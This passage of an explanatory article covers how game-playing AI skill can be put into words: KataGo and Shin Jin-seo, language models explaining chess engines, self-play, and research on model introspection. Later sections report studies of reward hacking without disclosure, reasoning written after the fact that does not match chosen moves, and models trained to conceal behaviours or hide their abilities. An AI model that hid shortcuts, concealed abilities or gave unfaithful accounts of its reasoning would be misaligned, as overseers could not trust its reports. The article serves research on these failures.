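In the second game, KataGo began one of the long opening sequences introduced by Go programs, in which a single mistake can ruin a position. Shin played more than 50 moves of it without error, settling a quarter of the board, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. In the first game, however, KataGo had placed an early stone at an unusual distance from Shin's corner. Shin thought the move was about a one-point mistake, but told Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that it had made a month of preparation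 useless. A player who knew only the sequence would not know how to respond to such a move.

Shin can rely on more than sequences, and in the middle of the second game he won a fight that no one could have memorised. Park Jung-sang, a professional player and commentator, thought that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026). Shin says that AI has enormously improved human play in the opening and the endgame, but that the middle game still decides the result (*Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, Korea JoongAng Daily).

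In *Go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz he thought Shin had calculated better than KataGo in all three games, but that KataGo had judged positions better. Shin could foresee two possible outcomes, each with a lead of several points, and not know which was better. KataGo makes that judgement by combining hundreds of internal signals, most of which mean nothing to a human. If Morse is right, the part of KataGo's skill that people have found hardest to learn is the part closest to tacit knowledge.

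But Morse can put some of what people have learned from KataGo into words. Players used to treat standard opening sequences as units to complete. They have learned from programs that at any point in a sequence, it may be better to stop and play elsewhere. Morse thinks that strong players now rely more on general principles like this than on exact sequences.

Morse also describes how a player can find such principles even though KataGo explains nothing. The player forms a theory, for example that a certain exchange of moves will gain half a point, and plays it out on the board. If KataGo's estimate falls by three points instead, the theory is wrong, and the player has to work out why and try again. Morse warns against looking at the program's answer first, because the player then has no theory to test. Weaker players often do this and become far too confident that a move is correct, when all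 they know is that KataGo prefers it.

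## Explaining a chess engine's moves in words

Go players like Morse have to work out KataGo's reasons for themselves. Some researchers have instead tried to get explanations in words, by attaching a language model to a game-playing network or by having one describe the network's play. An explanation may sound right to a reader, help someone play better, or accurately describe what produced the move, and it can do one of these without the others. For example, a plausible remark about king safety might help a student choose good moves even if the network preferred the move for another reason.

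### How QUEEN connects Leela to a language model

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a program that recommends a chess move and explains it. QUEEN contains a Leela network with 240 million weights and SmolLM3, a general-purpose language model with about 3 billion. Leela networks of this family also learn from self-play games (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026). Bhaskar and colleagues kept Leela's weights fixed while they trained the rest of QUEEN.

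They joined the two networks with 16 trainable blocks placed between the layers of the language model. Whenever QUEEN produces a word, each block compares the language model's activations with Leela's activations for the 64 squares and decides how much to take from each square. In simplified form, the block computes

new d = d + tanh(α) × Σ a(s) × v(s)

where d stands for the language model's activations, v(s) for information drawn from Leela's activations for square s, and a(s) for the weight on that square. The number α starts at zero. Since tanh(0) is also zero, Leela has no influence at first, and training lets its information in gradually. Early blocks read Leela's early layers and later blocks read its later ones.

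The language model cannot interpret Leela's activations through an untrained connection, so Bhaskar and colleagues trained the blocks on questions whose answers a program can generate and check. The first questions were about where the pieces stand, and the next were about what they can do, such as which pieces can give check. Later questions covered the same two topics for the position after a given sequence of up to eight moves. At the end of this stage, QUEEN correctly answered 99.97% of new questions about where pieces currently stand, and 96.1% of questions about what pieces could do in a future position.

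QUEEN's training had not yet included explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, wrote examples for 15,000 positions. Each example contained some prose, a best move, the line expected to follow, a few promising moves and an evaluation. The researchers kept the 8,602 examples in which the recommended move was legal and, according to Stockfish, reduced the expected score by no more than 10 percentage points. Training on these produced the first version of QUEEN that could explain a move.

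Seven rounds of further training followed. Each round repeated these steps for a large pool of positions:

1. QUEEN explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. QUEEN explains the position that follows each of those moves.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three later explanations into one explanation of the original position.
4. The researchers train QUEEN to produce the merged explanation directly.

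The merged explanation recommends the move that leaves the opponent worst off:

value now = the highest value of −V(after m) over the three moves m,

where V is the evaluation from the opponent's side. If the three positions are worth −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns to the opponent, the best move is the one that leads to −2.25, and the original position is worth +2.25 to the player. The merged text uses the explanation of that line to say why the move is good, and the other two to say why the alternatives are worse. AlphaZero's network learns in a similar way to predict the result of a search without searching, but QUEEN learns to predict a written analysis.

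### How well QUEEN plays

Over the seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated Elo rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. Each rating comes from only 32 games against eight chess programs, so the margin of error is probably more than 100 points either way. An error of that size could explain QUEEN's apparent loss of about 100 points in the fifth round, but not its lead of almost 500 points over Gemini. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test newer frontier models, so the result doesn't show that QUEEN plays better than the best current language models.

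QUEEN was less reliable at supporting its recommendations with concrete lines than at recommending moves. On 1,000 ordinary positions, its recommended move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but the whole line it predicted was free of mistakes by either side only 66.6% of the time. Sol's figures were 86.8% and 61.5%.

### How much of the result is Leela's knowledge

Leela is only one source of what QUEEN says:

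| Source | Contribution to QUEEN |
|---|---|
| Leela | Activations for the position, available at every word |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The first example explanations |
| Stockfish | Rejecting bad moves and lines, supplying a good move when all three candidates were mistakes, and correcting the numerical evaluations |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The wording of the merged explanations |

To measure Leela's contribution, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version on the same questions and examples but gave it a written list of the pieces and their squares instead of Leela's activations. It rated 514, the same as a model that lost all 32 games. In tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a mistake 9.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the version with Leela. Another version received Leela's activations but skipped the questions. It also rated 514, and its first move avoided a mistake only 1.3% of the time. Leela's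 activations were therefore useful only once the language model had learned to read them.

These comparisons stop before the seven rounds, because generating the data for the rounds takes a lot of compute, so they can't show where the later 915-point gain came from. Leela stayed frozen, so either the language model got better at extracting knowledge already in Leela, or it learned chess itself from well over a million merged explanations. Stockfish had filtered those explanations, and there was no comparison without that filter.

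It is also possible that the version without Leela failed because it found a written list harder to use, not because it lacked Leela's judgement. A fairer control would replace Leela with a network that encodes the board without knowing how to play well. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*. Their system, LLAMIA, feeds activations from another Leela network into a language model with 14 billion weights. They compared it with three versions trained on the same tasks:

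| What the language model received | Human moves predicted | Commentary score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No engine | 34% | 0.13 |
| Activations from a simple board encoder | 39% | 0.29 |
| Leela's top moves and evaluations as text | 45% | 0.40 |
| The same text plus Leela's activations | 53% | 0.75 |

Shuffling Leela's activations removed most of the advantage over text, which is better evidence that Leela's own processing of the position matters, and not only the extra capacity and a readable board. A language model scored the commentary, but skilled human players also preferred LLAMIA's commentary to the text-only version's in 72% of 180 comparisons.

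Harini and colleagues call the gap between the last two rows a "verbalization debt" and argue that text cannot faithfully convey what Leela represents. But their text was a fixed summary listing moves, probabilities and values, and a better description might have closed some of the gap. The activations also led to better commentary, which is itself text, so at least some of the information missing from the summary can be put into words. The result therefore doesn't show that Leela's knowledge cannot be expressed.

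Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether QUEEN merely copies Leela's move and adds a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose Leela's top move 46.2% of the time, so it is evidently doing more than copying. But in the other 53.8%, QUEEN explained a different move, so its explanation can't simply be an account of Leela's choice.

Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Sol's examples with template sentences about features such as mobility and king safety, which Stockfish's programmers had defined by hand. After three rounds, this version was rated 2497 and QUEEN 2346, so strong play did not require Sol's prose. But the initial vocabulary in both versions came from human chess. Nothing in the training would reward QUEEN for coining a term for an idea that Leela uses but chess players have never named.

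### Explanations that only sound right

Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy in chess commentary. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split commentary into small claims and had a language model check them with chess tools. For example, "the queen attacks the bishop on b4" is false if another piece blocks the way. GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of such claims wrong without tools and 9.2% with them.

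A language model that rated the same kind of commentary without these checks missed many of the errors, because it had no reliable way to tell true statements about the board from false ones. Hebbar and colleagues found 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were false, and the model still gave 39.8% of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

GPT-5.6 Sol graded QUEEN's explanations with access to Stockfish's analysis. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gave QUEEN 4.45 for fluency and 3.51 for the soundness of the lines discussed, but only 2.76 for the correct use of chess concepts. Sol gave its own explanations 3.61 for concepts. Part of that lead may come from a bias toward its own style, but it also scored Gemini's explanations higher than QUEEN's, at 3.30.

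One of QUEEN's published explanations contains errors that a beginner could find. It describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although black knights start on b8 and g8. It also counts Black's two bishops as an advantage when White also has two. The recommended queen move may still be good. Stockfish checked the moves and evaluations in QUEEN's training data, but nothing checked whether the prose used concepts correctly. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a false idea can pass through the merging step into the next round.

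### Following a strategy from its description

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) tests explanations by giving them to someone who has to play. The earlier sugar factory study similarly gave learners' written instructions to novices. In the chess paper, a language model writes the instructions, and the strategy comes from Stockfish.

For each puzzle, Cui and colleagues built a small tree containing Stockfish's best move at each of the player's turns and up to three strong replies at each of the opponent's. A language model turned the tree into a short description. A player then tried to solve the puzzle with the description at hand, and Stockfish evaluated the final position. The researchers converted the evaluation into an estimated chance of winning:

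score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)),

where c is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An equal position scores 0.5, and an advantage of three pawns scores about 0.75.

A description might tell the player how to meet the most likely reply but not the others. To detect this, Cui and colleagues tried three replies at each of the opponent's turns and continued with the one that the player handled worst. On 100 puzzles, two language models acting as players got these average scores:

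| Information given to the player | OpenAI's o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of relevant concepts, such as "fork" | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| o3's description of the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The description after o3 had revised it | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish playing the moves | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Scores were slightly lower with the first description than with the tree, mainly because a short text can leave out replies or describe them unclearly. For o3, the drop was 0.038, about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and revision recovered it. But when the weaker gpt-oss-120b wrote and revised the descriptions, revision lowered o3's score from 0.795 to 0.678, often by adding confident but incorrect analysis. The names of concepts did not help o3 at all; knowing that a position contains a fork, for example, doesn't tell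 a player which move creates it.

Cui and colleagues also gave 30 university students puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. The students averaged 0.437 without help, 0.513 with o3's descriptions and 0.531 with the book's solutions. The best possible score was 0.722. When the test followed only the opponent's strongest reply, students scored slightly higher with o3's descriptions than with the book's solutions, 0.604 to 0.573. Both differences between o3 and the book are small compared with the variation among students, but they are consistent with o3 describing the main line well and the alternatives less well.

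An explanation can help even if it is partly wrong. In one puzzle, White gives up the queen on d5 and then wins Black's queen with a knight fork. The book's explanation is a single sentence. The language model's longer description includes the fork but misidentifies the captured knight as a pawn. A reader could still follow the right moves, though such errors may confuse a less confident player.

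This is good evidence that words can convey a strategy for a particular puzzle. It doesn't show that readers learned an idea they could use elsewhere, which Schut and colleagues tested with grandmasters. A student can succeed by following "If the bishop takes, take the queen" without knowing why it works.

### Testing ideas in unseen continuations

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) ask whether an idea used to explain a move holds beyond the examples it came from. They express each idea, or motif, as a short computer program that returns true or false for a position. For example, a motif might return true when the player to move is ahead in material.

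To explain why Stockfish prefers one move over another, the researchers collect three groups of later positions. Positives follow the preferred move and keep its advantage, while negatives follow the weaker move. Nearby negatives also follow the preferred move, but the player later errs and loses the advantage. The researchers give a language model four positives and four negatives, and it proposes motifs that should be true only of the positives. They then test each motif on eight unseen positions from each group and score it by its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

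Suppose a language model proposes the motif "Black has a pawn on d6". It might be true of all eight positives and false of all eight negatives, but also true of every nearby negative, because the later error did not move the pawn. The motif would then distinguish the two first moves without explaining the advantage. Its accuracy on the three groups would be 100%, 100% and 0%, so its score would be 0.

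Language models often proposed such details when asked directly. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, once attributed an advantage to the white queen being on d1 and the black queen on a5. Claude Fable 5 averaged a score of 3.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 6.2%.

Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has the language model propose general motifs before it explains any move. The model makes 100 attempts, proposing one motif in each, and a program counts how often the motif holds in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. For example, "ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the difference exceeds one percentage point and the motif does not largely duplicate a better one. To explain a move, it picks motifs that separate winning from losing positions in general and also fit the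 examples for that move.

BinProp raised the scores of all eight models, including Fable 5's to 29.6% and Sol's to 20.5%. It also raised all eight models' scores in Go, where the positions came from KataGo's analysis. Fable 5's Go score rose from 15.9% to 31.4%.

A program that answered true or false at random would score about 35% on average, because it would be right about half the time in each group and the score is the lowest of the three group results. Real motifs can do worse than chance because positions in a group resemble one another, so a motif that is wrong about one is often wrong about most of them. BinProp's ideas are clearly better than those from direct questions, but they often fail to identify what makes the preferred move good.

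Other evidence suggests that the score measures something useful. Press and Golubev built simple evaluation formulas from sets of ten motifs, and the formulas with higher-scoring motifs matched Stockfish's choice of the better continuation more often. Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations from BinProp with those from direct questions. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance.

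Many of the motifs are familiar, such as a dangerous passed pawn or having two bishops against one. A few are unusual, such as the share of the opponent's legal moves that put the moving piece at risk. People can understand all of them, but that is partly because the method only considers ideas that a language model can name and write as a short program.

Press and Golubev also scored descriptions that Fable 5 wrote using Cui and colleagues' method. The descriptions averaged only 2.4%, or 2.8% with access to the example positions. This low score doesn't contradict the improvement in the players' results, because a plan for answering each reply may be very useful to a player without naming any property that the good positions share.

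### Whether the explanations are faithful

The four systems have evidence for different standards:

| System | Sounds right | Helps someone play | Faithful to the engine's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | Fluent, but often wrong about concepts | Not tested on readers | Not tested |
| LLAMIA | Players preferred it to a text-only version | Not tested on readers | Not tested |
| Strategy descriptions | Not the main test, and some contain errors | Yes, in the puzzle described | They convey the engine's moves, not its reasons |
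| BinProp | Weak evidence from titled players | Not tested on readers | Not claimed |

Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the engine's strategy, but a player can recover every move from such a description without learning what made the engine choose it. Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether motifs reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp does not use the engine's internals, and it adds the wording after scoring the motifs.

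Access to Leela's activations doesn't guarantee that QUEEN's explanations are faithful. QUEEN's first training task was to recover the board from those activations. It could therefore work out where the pieces are and then explain the position using what the language model itself has learned about chess.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined methods in which one language model describes another's activations. On a standard set of factual questions, a model that saw only the original text did at least as well on average as one that saw the activations. When the two models knew different things, the describing model often answered from its own knowledge.

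Researchers could test QUEEN directly by changing Leela's activations while preserving the board position that QUEEN reads from them. They could start from the patching experiments on Leela's look-ahead. If they disrupted Leela's information about a future rook move, a faithful explanation should stop giving that move as a reason, but QUEEN should still answer questions about the pieces correctly. Bhaskar and colleagues report no such experiment. The test would also have to distinguish Leela's reasons from QUEEN's own, since the two often choose different moves. Whether a language model can describe its own reasons is a separate problem.

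Faithful explanations could also start from the network's computation instead of text. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke Leela's computation into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern. They labelled some features in words and checked the labels against rules. One feature labelled as knight movement was active only on squares a knight could reach, though it was inactive on about 39% of them. They then removed features one at a time and measured how the probability of a move changed.

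Lin and colleagues applied this method to a position where White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7. The features showed that Leela took account of the white bishop on d3, which the checkmate relies on, and of the squares defended by a black rook. They attributed the checkmate's low probability to Leela giving too much weight to defence around the pawn on g2.

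That is a reason in words, and interventions on the network support it. But people chose the labels and interpreted the connections, and some labels match their features only loosely. A feature labelled as a check that forces the loss of a rook or queen was active in only 11.6% of the cases its rule covered. The short description of such a feature omits whatever determines when it becomes active.

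## Whether language models can report what training taught them

A language model that has learned a game can answer questions about why it chose a move, which AlphaZero and Leela cannot do. Unlike QUEEN, it uses a single network both to play and to write. It is an open question whether the model has access to what it learned.

### Self-play between language models

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, gets one card and may bet one more chip. The higher card wins unless somebody folds.

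The same model plays both sides, and a prompt specifies which side it is on. On each turn it writes reasoning and then a move, and the game program uses only the move. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

The training algorithm then changes the probability of everything the player wrote, in proportion to

A = R − b,

where R is the player's reward and b is a running average of the rewards for that side in that game. The average matters because the two sides may not have equal chances. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, while a draw counts as −0.4 and 0.4.

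The algorithm treats the reasoning and the move alike. If the model gives a false reason for a good move and wins, the false reason becomes more likely too. Sound reasoning has an advantage only if it leads to better moves over many games.

After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games by a larger language model. The average scores were:

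| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play on these simple games produced large gains in mathematics only in the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The other two models gained 2.0 and 1.4 percentage points. Self-play may therefore have brought out abilities that the base models had already learned from text. The results in games also suggest this. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a base model won an average of 18.7% of its games before self-play and 59.5% afterwards, but an instruction-trained model without self-play won 57.6%.

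A language model, unlike AlphaZero, is trained on text about probability and poker before its first game, so it may already have words for much of what self-play teaches it.

### How far the written reasoning states the skill

In one published example, the model holds a jack and its opponent has bet. The model writes that calling would certainly lose two chips, while folding would lose one, so it folds. This reason is correct and complete, since the jack is the lowest card in the game, and a beginner could learn the rule from it. If this calculation produced the move, that part of the model's skill is not tacit.

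Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the written reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, expected-value calculations like this one appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions, while case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. The researchers take this as evidence that patterns of reasoning carry over from games to mathematics.

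These figures describe what the models wrote, which may not be what determined their moves. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the written reasoning affected the moves. They could have edited the written calculation partway through, for instance to say that folding costs three chips, and checked whether the model then called.

The written reasoning can also disappear during training. Without separate averages for the two sides, the model's responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it wrote little more than "bet". Its score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With separate averages, responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. Written reasoning evidently helped with the tests, but the reward did not require it.

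Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, come closer to testing faithfulness. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 7 billion weights to play chess, basing rewards on a chess engine's evaluations rather than on self-play. Before this stage, one version had learned to name the best move immediately, while another had learned to write out the best line of four to six moves, with an evaluation at the end.

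The version that had learned single moves and the version that had learned whole lines became about equally strong. But the single-move version often wrote reasoning unrelated to the move it then chose, even as its moves improved. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it was good at choosing moves but weak at reasoning about them in words, and may have been rationalising a choice it had already made. That would be a case of no access. The whole-line version mostly kept its reasoning consistent with its moves.

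Another language model judged whether the reasoning was consistent with the move, a check that could detect only mismatches. Reasoning that agrees with the move still may not have led to it, so the study gives stronger evidence that one version's reasoning was unfaithful than that the other's was faithful. The study also suggests that what a model learns before reinforcement learning affects whether it can explain itself later.

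Research on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by an unintended shortcut, shows a similar pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in a prompt without a matching increase in how often they mention them. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that models often write out their intention when a shortcut takes many steps, but frequently take simple shortcuts without mentioning them. Written reasoning seems to reveal most when the model needs it to complete the task. Recent models solve more problems without written reasoning. Wang and colleagues (November 2026) link this improvement closely to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, which is evidence against attributing it to self-play.

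### When the reward depends on what an agent signals

In *SPIRAL*, a player gains nothing by telling its opponent how sure it is. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cooperative form of self-play in which such signals matter. Three copies of the language model Gemma 2 9B work together to answer a factual question. One copy passes the question to two helpers, one of which can search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

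Each helper can search before it replies, and marks its reply as an answer or, if it is unsure, as a hedge. The copy that asked sees both replies and their marks, but not which helper sent which. In one example, the copy asks where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One helper searches and answers that it came from the Forges de Pompey. The other guesses Australia without searching and marks this as a hedge. The copy that asked chooses the reply marked as an answer, which is correct.

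All three copies share one reward:

reward = accuracy of the final answer − δ × number of searches,

where δ is a small cost. No term in the reward mentions hedging. Eisenstein and colleagues explain why honest hedging should emerge anyway with a simplified game, in which each helper either searches and answers confidently or guesses and hedges. If one helper is confident and the other hedges, the group uses the confident reply. Otherwise it picks one at random.

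Suppose that on a certain question the Wikipedia helper is right 80% of the time after searching, the PubMed helper 40%, and either of them 30% when guessing, and that a search costs 0.05. These are the rewards for the two helpers:

| | PubMed helper searches and answers | PubMed helper guesses and hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia helper searches and answers | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Wikipedia helper guesses and hedges | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.30, 0.30 |

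If both helpers are confident, the group is right only 60% of the time, because it may pick the worse answer. The PubMed helper does better by hedging, which raises its reward from 0.55 to 0.80. The Wikipedia helper does better by searching, whatever the other does. So each helper's mark becomes a useful signal of how likely that helper is to be right.

In training, the researchers generated 32 conversations for each question. They found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward and trained the model to imitate the best conversation that followed it. Averaging across conversations with the same sequence makes the model less likely to learn from a lucky guess. After three rounds, they tested the model alone, with one search tool. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

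| Search tool and questions | Before self-play: score | Searches | After self-play: score | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, biomedical | 0.577 | 98.4% | 0.568 | 22.8% |
| PubMed, general | 0.112 | 97.7% | 0.235 | 19.1% |
| Wikipedia, biomedical | 0.423 | 97.2% | 0.538 | 18.2% |
| Wikipedia, general | 0.338 | 99.5% | 0.321 | 48.0% |

The trained model had learned when a search was worth making, but it sometimes searched too little. On an unfamiliar set of questions about obscure subjects, the Wikipedia version's score fell from 0.521 before training to 0.434 after.

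The model's confidence, meaning how inclined it was to answer rather than hedge, also became a better predictor of whether it was right. By this measure, self-play did almost as well as directly training the model to answer when right and hedge when wrong.

A further experiment shows that the incentive mattered. The researchers let the copy asking the questions see which helper had sent each reply. That copy could then learn to trust the PubMed helper on medicine and ignore the marks, so the helpers had less reason to hedge accurately. As the researchers had predicted, the marks became a worse guide to accuracy.

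This is good evidence that self-play can train an agent to report something about its own knowledge when the reward depends on the report. But the agent reports very little, because a hedge only indicates that an answer may be wrong, not where the answer came from or why it is doubtful. The model also knew what hedging meant before self-play. When it received one confident reply and one hedge, it already passed on the confident one 80% of the time. Self-play taught it when to use a familiar signal, which is easier than learning to describe a new skill.

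### Describing a behaviour learned from examples

No one seems to have published an experiment in which a language model is trained by self-play and then asked to describe what it learned. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers train an existing model further on examples they have chosen, rather than through self-play.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices or writing insecure computer code, without naming the behaviour. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models described the behaviour with significant accuracy when asked. One stated that the code it wrote was insecure.

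Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could also give details. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth always chose between two condos, for example, and Thor between two refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight w between −100 and 100. A character chose the option with the higher total,

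score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where each a is the value of an attribute, put on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two condos are otherwise equal. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.5 = 52. One with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 28, so Macbeth chooses the first. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never saw a weight.

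The researchers then inferred the weights the models were using from their new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations with the same weights were only 0.10 and −0.01. The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense.

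A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. But when the researchers trained the models further on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became more accurate at reporting preferences they had before any fine-tuning.

These models could therefore state, at least roughly, a rule they had learned only from examples. But the rule was easy to state because the question named all five attributes and the model only had to supply numbers. A chess-playing model would first have to identify which factors it was weighing, and it might have no names for them.

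Some models can also describe changes that their training examples did not demonstrate. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model toxic in general. The resulting models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model rated itself, and as more harmful than models corrected by further training rated themselves.

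### How an accurate description can arise

A correct description doesn't prove that the model examined itself, because fine-tuning might change the behaviour and the description together. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to respond to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model also became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to associate each prompt with its word, and gave the same word when asked to predict its own response.

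The change behind a self-description can be very simple. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced accurate self-descriptions by training an extremely small set of added weights. Pushing the model's activations in a single direction reproduced nearly all of the effect. The direction differed between tasks, so they found no general ability for self-description. A single direction may be enough to represent a tendency to take risks, but there is no reason to expect it to be enough for a skill learned over millions of games.

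*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to train a more general ability. The researchers trained hundreds of copies of a language model to behave in different ways, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one set of added weights, the adapter, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. In a test on 56 other models that had learned to conceal what they did, an AI investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method.

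One of their models had learned 52 habits that exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores responses during training. Without the adapter, the model reported two of these habits. With it, the model reported 16, but never their shared purpose, which was to get a high score. The adapter also produced false reports. Two models were hiding some of their abilities, and with the adapter 33.0% of their responses described something of this kind, but so did 15.8% of the responses from similar models that were not hiding any.

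### Comparing a model's self-knowledge with an outsider's

A language model can give a plausible but wrong account of how it adds two numbers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, while another determined that the last digit had to be 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

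Anyone who knows school arithmetic could have given that explanation without knowing anything about Claude, much as outsiders in the human experiments could guess the reasons people gave for their own behaviour. The test for privileged access therefore compares a model with an outsider that has the same evidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 new questions, and several predictors have to name the second letter of each answer:

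| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always names the most common letter | 30 |
| A different model, trained on the first model's past answers | 45 |
| The model itself, trained on the same past answers | 60 |

The model scores 60 at predicting its own behavior and the outsider scores 45, which suggests that the model has information about itself that its past answers do not contain. If the outsider had also scored 60, the model's self-predictions would be just as accurate but would give no evidence of privileged access.

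In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. They asked questions such as "What is the second character of your output?" and did not let the models write any reasoning first. After training on facts about its own behaviour, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time on new tasks. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More training data did not close these gaps.

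The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o to behave differently, without training it on any statements about the new behaviour. Its predictions of its own answers partly followed the change. Where the answers had changed, the predictions matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

The models' ability to predict their own behavior had clear limits. Before training, their predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, they could not beat that baseline when predicting a property of a long response, such as the name of a story's main character. They also showed no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5%.

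Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by simulation, internally computing the answer it would give and then reading off the second letter. This would explain the failures on long responses, which a model can't compute all at once. It would also make the result less useful for explaining skill. A chess player who can predict that she would move her knight knows something about herself, but she may not know why she would make that move.

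### Controlling for similarity

An outsider may predict a model badly just because the two models are very different. In the invented example, suppose the researchers add a near twin, trained the same way from different random starting weights. If the twin gets 59 predictions right, similarity explains most of the model's 15-point advantage, and any special access the model has to itself accounts for about one point.

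Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity in this way. They compared 21 models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's probabilities show directly which sentence it favours. If it gives "The keys are here" 20 times the probability of "The keys is here", the difference is

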